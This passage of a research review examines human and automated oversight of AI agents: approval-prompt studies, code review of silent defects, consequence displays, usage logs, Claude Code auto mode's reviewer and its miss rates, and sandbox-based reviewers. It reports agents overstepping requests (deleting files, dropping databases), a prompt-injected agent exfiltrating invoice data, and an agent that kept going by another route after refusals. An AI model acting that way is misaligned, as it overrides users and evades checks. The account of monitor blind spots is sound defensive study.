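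These approvals may not all have been mistakes. Yan counts anything outside the assigned task as overreach, and one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The call seems harmless, and between 84% and 100% of each group allowed it. Without it, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%. Buying travel insurance for $12 is largely a matter of taste. The purpose of a prompt is to get permission that the original request lacked, and someone who reads the insurance prompt and says yes has given it.

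Deleting the timesheet is the only destructive action among the seven. About 35% of the people who saw every action approved it, as did 36% of those with the automated reviewer and 59% of those whose rules led to a prompt. There is also some evidence that people approved actions they didn't want. Before the simulated day, participants said how an assistant should handle several kinds of action. In the group with rules, 56 of the overreach prompts were for something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, but that is a lot of reversals for a short session with nothing at stake.

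The study has some weaknesses. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone. The result is similar among the 94 people from the random phase, though only 16 of them were in the rules group. That group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, compared with 20 points in the full sample. Its gap from the automated reviewer's group isn't statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. No ethics board reviewed the study, because Yan worked without an institution that had one. The participants gave consent, and the simulation touched no real accounts, which made it safer but meant that nobody could lose money or a file.

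### Code that looked fine

An operator also has to decide whether to accept an agent's finished work, which usually involves more to examine than one line on a screen and more time to do it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that the supplied tests missed, and one that failed the tests and had a comment pointing out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

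People readily found the problem when the tests failed, but they fixed silent defects in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher for the defects people fixed than for those they missed, so asking reviewers how sure they are would do little to identify bad reviews.

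Few of them had simply trusted the tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened with each silent defect:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
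| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of twelve people fixed it. In another task, the agent's code merged classes that ran back to back because it had `<=` where it needed `<`, and only one of twelve people fixed it. The share of people who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

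The same kind of mistake could be destructive in the example shop. A cleanup script with the wrong comparison sign might delete current orders along with expired ones. The developer could read the script, run it on a sample and still feel sure it was correct.

The share of silent defects that programmers fixed rose with their skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results fit the West Point comparison, where skill at the task may also have mattered most.

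Feedback also seems to have helped. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but more often recognised what a check had revealed. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the improvement, since one participant began to think there was a trap in the questions. Participants were still almost as confident as before when they were wrong.

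A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. If it holds, an occasional visible failure would keep an operator alert only until the agent's next success.

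The researchers also looked for signs of good checking that a computer could detect. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent more of the time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, which may mean they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing didn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of task.

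### Displays that show the consequence

Some actions are dangerous only because of what came before them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary, so even an attentive reviewer sees nothing on the screen to object to.

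The researchers divided 80 volunteers equally among four displays. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| Display | Unsafe actions stopped | Harmless actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
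| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The last display put the user's restriction at the top and the exact pending action below it. One statement connected the two, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement didn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to decide whether it was one. The reviewer could check the statement by opening the records behind it.

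Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe actions was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new display than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People also decided about five seconds faster with the new display. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the new display didn't help, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each version.

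This gives some support to AWS's advice to show reviewers the data behind an action and its possible consequences. But the fuller displays take longer to read, and people who saw them refused harmless actions slightly more often. At the earlier rates of $60 an hour for a reviewer and $5 for a mistaken refusal, the consequence display costs about 57 cents more per action than the short description. If one action in a thousand is harmful, the display is worth the extra money when a harmful action would cost more than about $1,900. An operator would want it for the production database, but probably not for the test one.

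That calculation assumes that the catch rates would hold if one action in a thousand were harmful, which they probably wouldn't. On average, half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, and people miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. The differences between displays are also uncertain because only 20 people used each one, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. All the statements about consequences that volunteers saw were correct. Hossain and colleagues want the next study to include wrong ones, because a confident but false summary could produce the automation bias that the display is meant to prevent.

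### Watching an agent use websites

Most studies so far concern people who are asked to make a decision. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who watch an agent and can stop it. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, which is a design that misleads or pressures users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the other eight. Participants could pause the recording, let it continue, or skip the rest to show that they disagreed.

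People generally did better when they oversaw the agent than when they worked alone. They avoided the ticked box 80% of the time instead of 33%, and a confusingly worded question 82% instead of 45%. Tang and colleagues say that oversight improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show ten improvements, four ties at 100% and two tasks where people did worse.

Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. In an earlier phase without human supervision, Operator had avoided eleven of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With a person overseeing it, average avoidance was 98% for those eleven patterns and 54% for the other five. People working alone had averaged 33% on the same five. So on these five, people did better with the agent than without it, but they still often accepted the manipulation. Only about eleven people judged each pattern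 in each condition, so these averages are rough.

Overseeing the agent also narrowed what people noticed. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." People often avoided a dark pattern without recognising it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions.

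The display made this harder. Like the displays of many browser agents, it showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight people described switching between the two and often missing actions as they did, and thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Tang and colleagues suggest marking on the web page itself what the agent has read, which options it considered and what looked suspicious. They didn't test these markings, so Hossain's experiment is better evidence that a display can help.

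### Why the catch rates differ

The five studies measured different tasks, so a single average of their catch rates would mean little.

| Study | What people judged | How often it was bad | Share stopped or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands during a coding session | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code with a silent defect | 2 of 6 tasks, and 2 more failed visibly | 39% |
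| Hossain and colleagues | Single requests, with four displays | 6 of 12 | 45% to 76% |
| Yan | Plain descriptions of everyday actions | 7 of 18, or 7 of 10 after filtering | 60%, or 54% after filtering |
| Tang and colleagues | Recordings of a browser agent | One dark pattern per task | 25% to 100%, depending on the pattern |

The largest difference is probably what else people had to do. Anthropic's testers were working on code, and the prompts interrupted them. For Yan's and Hossain's participants, deciding what to allow was the whole job. In the flight simulator experiments of 1993, people likewise monitored an automatic system well only when they had no other work. The number of prompts can't explain most of the gap, because even early in a session Anthropic's testers caught only about 17%, compared with 45% for Hossain's participants using the least informative display. But nobody has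 yet varied the main task while keeping the agent, the prompts and the harmful actions the same.

The wording of the request also matters. A sentence about permanently deleting a timesheet is easier to understand than a shell command. Hossain's four displays differed by about 31 percentage points for the same set of actions, so presentation alone can make a large difference, at least to people who are paying attention.

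The frequency of bad actions affects how suspicious people are. Someone who has just refused two requests will read the next one differently from someone who has approved fifty harmless commands. In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve each action allowed 94% of the necessary ones, and Hossain's volunteers approved at least 86% of the harmless ones, so the high catch rates did not come from refusing almost everything.

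The studies also differed in what they counted as harm. Anthropic's low figure is more striking because its commands were clearly dangerous and should have been the easiest to refuse. This suggests that the testers mostly weren't reading the commands, or couldn't read them. Yan's participants spent around ten seconds on plain sentences, so their approvals probably had more to do with what they were willing to accept. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* spent minutes on each task and failed mainly because they didn't know what to test. Fewer prompts might help Anthropic's testers, but would do little for a programmer who has never thought of entering a refund as a test.

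A developer at the shop who is writing code while an agent resets a database is most like Anthropic's testers. A colleague who only reviews deletions, and can see the original request and the state of the backups, is more like Hossain's volunteers, though real requests would be harmful far less often. An approval prompt breaks even at a loss of about $13,000 if the reviewer catches 5% of harmful actions and about $1,100 if they catch 60%, with the other inputs to the earlier calculation unchanged.

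## Usage records and surveys of people supervising agents

In experiments, researchers know which actions are harmful and can measure the share that people catch. In ordinary work nobody labels the actions, so usage records show how often people approve, refuse and interrupt, but rarely whether they were right. However, the people in these records are doing their own work, and their mistakes have consequences for them.

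### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate for permission prompts suggests that many users click through them by reflex.

That may be true, but when nearly all requests are harmless, the approval rate is almost no evidence of how attentive users are. Suppose, as before, that one action in a thousand is harmful and that users refuse 3% of the harmless ones. They would approve 97.0% of all prompts if they caught none of the harmful actions, and 96.9% if they caught all of them. A perfect reviewer, who refused only harmful actions, would approve 99.9%.

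The experiment in which testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention. Users also reject plans more often than prompts, which is some further evidence because it shows that they refuse when they see a reason to. But people often reject a plan to get a revised one, and a plan offers more to disagree with than a single command does. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that users most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy, and that they sometimes tune out repeated prompts.

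The approval rate also seems to have risen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% for Claude Code. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also propose fewer commands worth refusing, and the users most likely to refuse may have changed their settings to see fewer prompts.

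### People who turn the prompts off

The 97% figure covers only the permission prompts that users see. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses these prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

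Many rules that let an agent run commands without approval allow more than they seem to. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have rules such as `python:*`, which lets the agent run any Python program. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. The Python rule allows nearly as much as the shell rule, because a Python program can run shell commands. A developer with the Python rule would still be asked to approve `dropdb -f shop_prod`, but not a Python script that deletes the same database.

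Some users deliberately turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had set the agent to approve everything. Some of these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, including a few of those 80, the prompt gave too little information for the user to make a decision. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever is in the script, so even an attentive reviewer learns little without opening the file. People seldom report sessions that went well, so these counts can't show how common either problem is.

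### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also tried to compare the harm done under manual approval with the harm done under auto mode, in which an automated reviewer decides. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

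In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something that the user had not explicitly requested and that scored at least 7 for severity, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, though, so they depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 in each group contained serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would still be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm was equally common in both groups. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind.

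The users also chose their own mode. If they follow Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing sensitive operations themselves, manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes are serious. A person in a manual session may not have seen the harmful action, because a rule like `python:*` lets commands through without a prompt. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside, so part of the gap may come from the rules rather than from careless reviewers.

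The grading model may tend to miss the same kinds of harm as the automated reviewer, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. Anthropic also gives no session counts for this comparison, so readers can't judge how much of the difference might be due to chance.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode causes less harm, but better evidence that serious unrequested harm still happens in sessions where people keep manual approval on.

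### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who have reached 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupt 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt around 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user, and the median turn is about 45 seconds.

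Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user who approves each step can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and interrupts when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the figures are averages over many users, so they don't show that the users who switch off approval are the ones who interrupt.

The data also don't show how any one person changed. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

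The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even among experienced users, more than 90% of turns go uninterrupted. Users interrupt mostly for mundane reasons. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the breakdown doesn't show how many.

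Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API, which companies use to build their own products. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% of those for complex ones. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share is right, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about once every 125 actions, which would remove most of the burden that makes people turn approval prompts off. The estimate is rough, because Claude judged each call from limited context and couldn't always tell real actions from tests.

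Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its records show that many experienced users don't want to work that way, but not whether those users suffered less damage. Anthropic also sells the product that these rules would slow down.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, roughly in line with Anthropic's figures. In about 46% of turns, they waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did this about as often in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, so people who delegate all the coding still look at the results.

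Pushing back after an agent has acted works well for code, which a developer can change before anyone uses it. It doesn't help if the agent has already deleted a shop's orders. Developers also can't push back on problems they don't notice. Using an automated scanner, Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it.

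Anthropic's logs show that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and Anthropic recommends training agents to do this as a safeguard. Baumann and colleagues found in their logs that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. They studied early adopters working on public projects, and they may have counted questions differently. Until someone explains the gap, it would be unwise to rely on an agent's own questions to prevent a deletion.

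### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Software teams usually submit new code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before it becomes part of the project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. Their 11,429 reviews cover about seven months of 2025.

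The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest, and inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. When the researchers instead compared the earlier and later parts of each person's history, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The two results are consistent, since the first five tenths average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, and the first increase, of 14.5 percentage points, is larger because it compares only the earliest and latest tenths.

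Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause of the increase in approvals. The main alternative is that the agents' code improved, which would make more approvals reasonable. Most of their findings fit both explanations.

| Finding | Fits habituation? | Fits better code? |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals of agents' pull requests rose | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewers wrote fewer inline comments | Yes | Yes, with fewer faults to point out |
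| Approvals of human pull requests fell | Yes, if people get used to agents specifically | Yes |
| Pull requests stayed about the same size | Yes | Yes |
| Approval rose with a reviewer's experience, not with the date | Yes | Only if the code improved as each team gained experience |

Yu and colleagues rely heavily on the comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more but kept inspecting as closely. But comments mainly record objections, and reviewers usually have fewer objections to changes they approve, so they can comment less even while reading every line.

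The strongest evidence for habituation is that, on average, approval rose with a reviewer's experience and barely changed with the date. The researchers fitted a model for each of 343 reviewers that predicted approval from the date and from how many reviews the person had already done. If approval had risen because agents improved for everybody at once, the date should have mattered more.

However, a reviewer's experience always increases with the date, and the typical reviewer in the study had done only 17 reviews, which isn't many for separating the effects of the two. The code could also have improved project by project. As a team learns to write better instructions for its agent, the pull requests get better while the reviewers gain experience.

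The time data don't show which explanation is right either. The median wait between a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so reviewers could have been reading faster or slower. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Planting known defects in some pull requests would test the explanations much better.

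Even in the latest tenth, reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests they looked at, though they may have been becoming less careful. They requested changes in about 6% of reviews and left comments without a verdict in the rest.

### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, half of them working in Sweden, between June and August 2026 and used the answers to design a survey. They recruited practitioners for the survey through industry contacts, Reddit and other social media. Of the 115 respondents in the final sample, 107 answered the questions about permissions. Most questions allowed several answers.

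| How respondents oversee an agent | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits before it starts | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review its changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files it reads | 26.2% |

Some interviewees set limits in advance by forbidding certain directories and commands. Others varied their attention by task, and 70.1% of respondents said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky. Deadlines led people to watch less closely. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of the code and shipped it once it passed a test.

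When a prompt appears, 47.7% of respondents said they read it carefully, 33.6% said they skim it and 20.6% said they approve by default. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything. One interviewee asks the agent to justify a deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it personally. The same person keeps backups in case something goes wrong.

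That interviewee also said that after they refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. It wasn't clear whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose separate answers for "not this command" and "not this approach". A developer in the shop who refuses `dropdb` on the production database presumably doesn't want the agent to drop it with a Python script instead.

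They also recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone, and that designers not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, so some of the approvals a system learned from might reflect fatigue rather than preference.

### When users of web agents step in

People who use agents on ordinary websites may supervise them differently from programmers. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete 20 tasks with a browser agent. The researchers chose half the tasks and the participants chose the other half. Participants could pause the agent, take over and hand control back. They took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves on the researchers' tasks, and 0.9 of 7.0 on their own.

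People stepped in mainly when the agent had made a mistake or got stuck, when it was ignoring a preference, or when the website was too complicated for it. Some preferences emerged only during the task. For example, people who asked for toothpaste often didn't mention a brand until they saw the agent heading for the wrong one. A few users took over early to prevent mistakes they might not be able to undo, especially on tasks they had already had to repeat.

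The researchers sorted the users into four groups:

- Hands-off users let the agent finish nearly everything.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and took many steps themselves.
- Collaborative users made short, early corrections and then handed control back.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and then usually finished the task themselves.

Because these come from only 20 people, they are better treated as descriptions than as established types. They still matter for design, because a hands-off user relies much more on the agent to judge when to ask.

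Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would intervene. Their best model was right on 85.3% of steps, but a rule that never predicted an intervention scored the same, because interventions were rare. The model was better than the rule at identifying the steps where people intervened, though it was still often wrong. An agent that used such predictions to decide when to ask got ratings 36.8% higher than the earlier agent. Only 16 people took part, four of whom had used both versions, and they rated usefulness and control rather than harm prevented.

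### Where self-reports and logs disagree

The logs support much of what practitioners say about their habits. Many say they let agents run and step in when necessary, and Claude Code's logs show that experienced users use automatic approval more and also interrupt more often. Still, someone who says they interrupt agents may do so in only one turn out of twenty.

The sources conflict most on how carefully people read what they are asked to approve. Seven in ten of Salerno's respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, while Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference between the two groups, but people also tend to overrate themselves on questions like this. In Salerno's survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behave, whereas almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain it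 in their own words, described partial understanding or none.

People's settings may also fail to enforce the limits they have in mind. Someone could truthfully tell Salerno that they would never let an agent delete anything, yet have a `python:*` rule that lets it delete files without asking. None of these studies compared people's stated limits with their own settings.

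## Tests of safeguards that replace or support human approval

If people approve requests by habit and write rules that allow more than they intend, an organisation can try to depend less on their attention. A second model can assess actions in their place, and technical limits can keep a bad action from doing lasting damage. Better approval prompts can also save people's attention for the decisions that most need it.

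### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer decides in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the early 2026 version, which worked as follows:

1. Fixed rules let some actions through without review. These include reading and searching files, editing files in the project folder, and anything that the user's own narrow rules allow.
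2. A fast filter checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It is a language model that answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the filter flags an action, the same model looks at it again and reasons through the case before deciding.
4. If the second check also goes against the action, the agent gets the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task.
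5. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the person. An unattended run ends instead.

The reviewer compares each action with more than twenty block rules, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the developer at the online shop asks for a reset of the test database, the request covers `dropdb -f shop_test` but not `dropdb -f shop_prod`, so the reviewer should block the second command.

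The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations of them. An agent that has reasoned its way to a bad decision might persuade the reviewer with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier." Anthropic also removes tool results from what the reviewer reads, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them.

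When Anthropic also showed the reviewer the agent's text and the tool results, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest cases but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. In the chosen design, the reviewer can't see tool results, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a database or guessed it. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of the missing information. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the reviewer now sees the repository's current status, which shows what would be lost.

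### How often it is wrong

Anthropic tested the early 2026 version on three sets of actions:

| Measure | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals among 10,000 ordinary actions by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most of the false refusals but also lets more harmful actions through. Suppose, as before, that one action in a thousand is harmful and a mistaken refusal costs $5. Over 10,000 actions, the second check avoids about 809 mistaken refusals, saving about $4,000, and lets through about one more harmful action. The check is worth adding only if a harmful action costs less than about $3,900, so a shop with a $100,000 production database would do better with the fast filter alone. But with that filter's false refusal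 rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach its twentieth refusal after about 235 harmless actions, and the approval prompts would come back. With the second check, the rate falls to 0.4%, and reaching the twentieth refusal would take about 5,000 harmless actions. Using a stricter setting only for sensitive systems might be a sensible compromise.

The 17% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. Its 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, runs from 9% to 30%. The 0.4% false refusal rate comes from 10,000 actions, so its interval is much narrower, from 0.3% to 0.5%.

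The interval also accounts only for random variation. The 52 cases came from Anthropic employees and include only actions that somebody refused or flagged later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on these cases, which usually makes a result look better than it would on new ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an independent stress test, AmPermBench, on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They found a miss rate of 81%, far higher than Anthropic's, and they attribute the difference to a very different workload.

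People don't always agree on what a user has authorised either. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether an agent had permission for each of 106 changes in simulated office tasks. They reached no majority for yes or no on 28 of the changes, and almost a quarter of all their answers were "unsure". Where there was a majority, it matched the benchmark's label 92% of the time. So some of a reviewer's apparent errors on ambiguous tasks may be cases that people would also dispute, though probably not enough to explain a miss rate of 81%.

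### Later tests of auto mode

In 2026, Anthropic made some of the reviewer's refusals final. For example, a user who wants to send secrets outside the organisation must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

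The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic had used some of those attacks to make the improvements. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also began at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, so most of the gain seems to extend to attacks Anthropic hadn't used. All the attacks were deliberately malicious, and a reviewer may do better or worse on an agent's honest mistakes.

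Another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, measured how often planted instructions could make an agent act against its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence that auto mode's reviewer helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the same models ran without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that automated review helps. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the model ran with full access and 5.8% of the time when it ran with OpenAI's automated reviewer.

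Auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did, but Anthropic acknowledges that the mode is arguably worse than having a person carefully review every action.

### Judging a command by its effects

Auto mode judges a command mostly from its text, but the same command can do different things in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a reviewer that runs the command in an isolated environment before judging it. Caper saves a copy of the environment, runs the command with the network switched off, and holds back the output. A separate model then reads a short report of which files changed, what the command tried to connect to and whether it read any passwords. The changes stay if the model allows the command; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

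In one example, the user asked for a routine database migration, but the command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model refused. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

Wu and colleagues compared several reviewers on 682 coding tasks with a risk of harm and on 102 tasks in which a routine command had a destructive side effect. Each of the 102 tasks had a harmless version with the same request and command.

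| Arrangement | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in its own program | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, because they share the same agent, reviewing model and surrounding program. But the reviewing model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the auto mode row doesn't measure the reviewer that Anthropic's customers get. Wu and colleagues also ran each task only once, and built the set of 102 tasks themselves.

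Wu and colleagues' most useful result is that the model could tell harmful cases from their harmless twins only when it was shown the actual effects. When it read the whole conversation but had no report of the effects, it wrongly blocked 62% of the harmless twins. Asking it to predict the effects reduced harm at least as much as showing it the real ones, but it still blocked 62% of the twins. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether people would benefit from a report of the actual effects, but they might, since a user who can't read a shell command can still understand that a database has lost a third of its size.

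Caper can undo only what happens inside its own environment. The network is off during the trial run because a sent email can't be recalled. If the shop's databases are on a separate server, `dropdb -f shop_prod` would fail to connect, and the report would show the attempted connection but not the orders the command would have deleted with network access.

### Limits that need nobody's attention

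Some safeguards work even if no person or model recognises the danger. They are worth having because harm from agents is often permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents damaging or leaking users' files. Among those with a known outcome, the harm was permanent in 40% and easy to repair in only 31%. People rarely report files they restored easily, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

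| Safeguard | What it covers | What it can't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Any action outside the access they give, including payments and messages | Mistakes within that access |
| Isolated environment | Damage to systems outside it | Damage inside it, and work that needs the real systems |
| Separate backups | Deletion or corruption of stored data | Changes since the last backup, payments, sent messages, leaks |
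| Delayed deletion | Deletions that somebody notices in time | Most overwriting, payments, sent messages, leaks |
| Undo | Changes in a system that keeps earlier versions | Anything that has left that system |

#### Narrow credentials

An agent whose credential opens only `shop_test` can't delete the customers' orders, however badly it misunderstands the request. Narrow credentials are also one of the few safeguards here that can prevent a payment or a message, because an agent without access to the bank account can't pay anyone.

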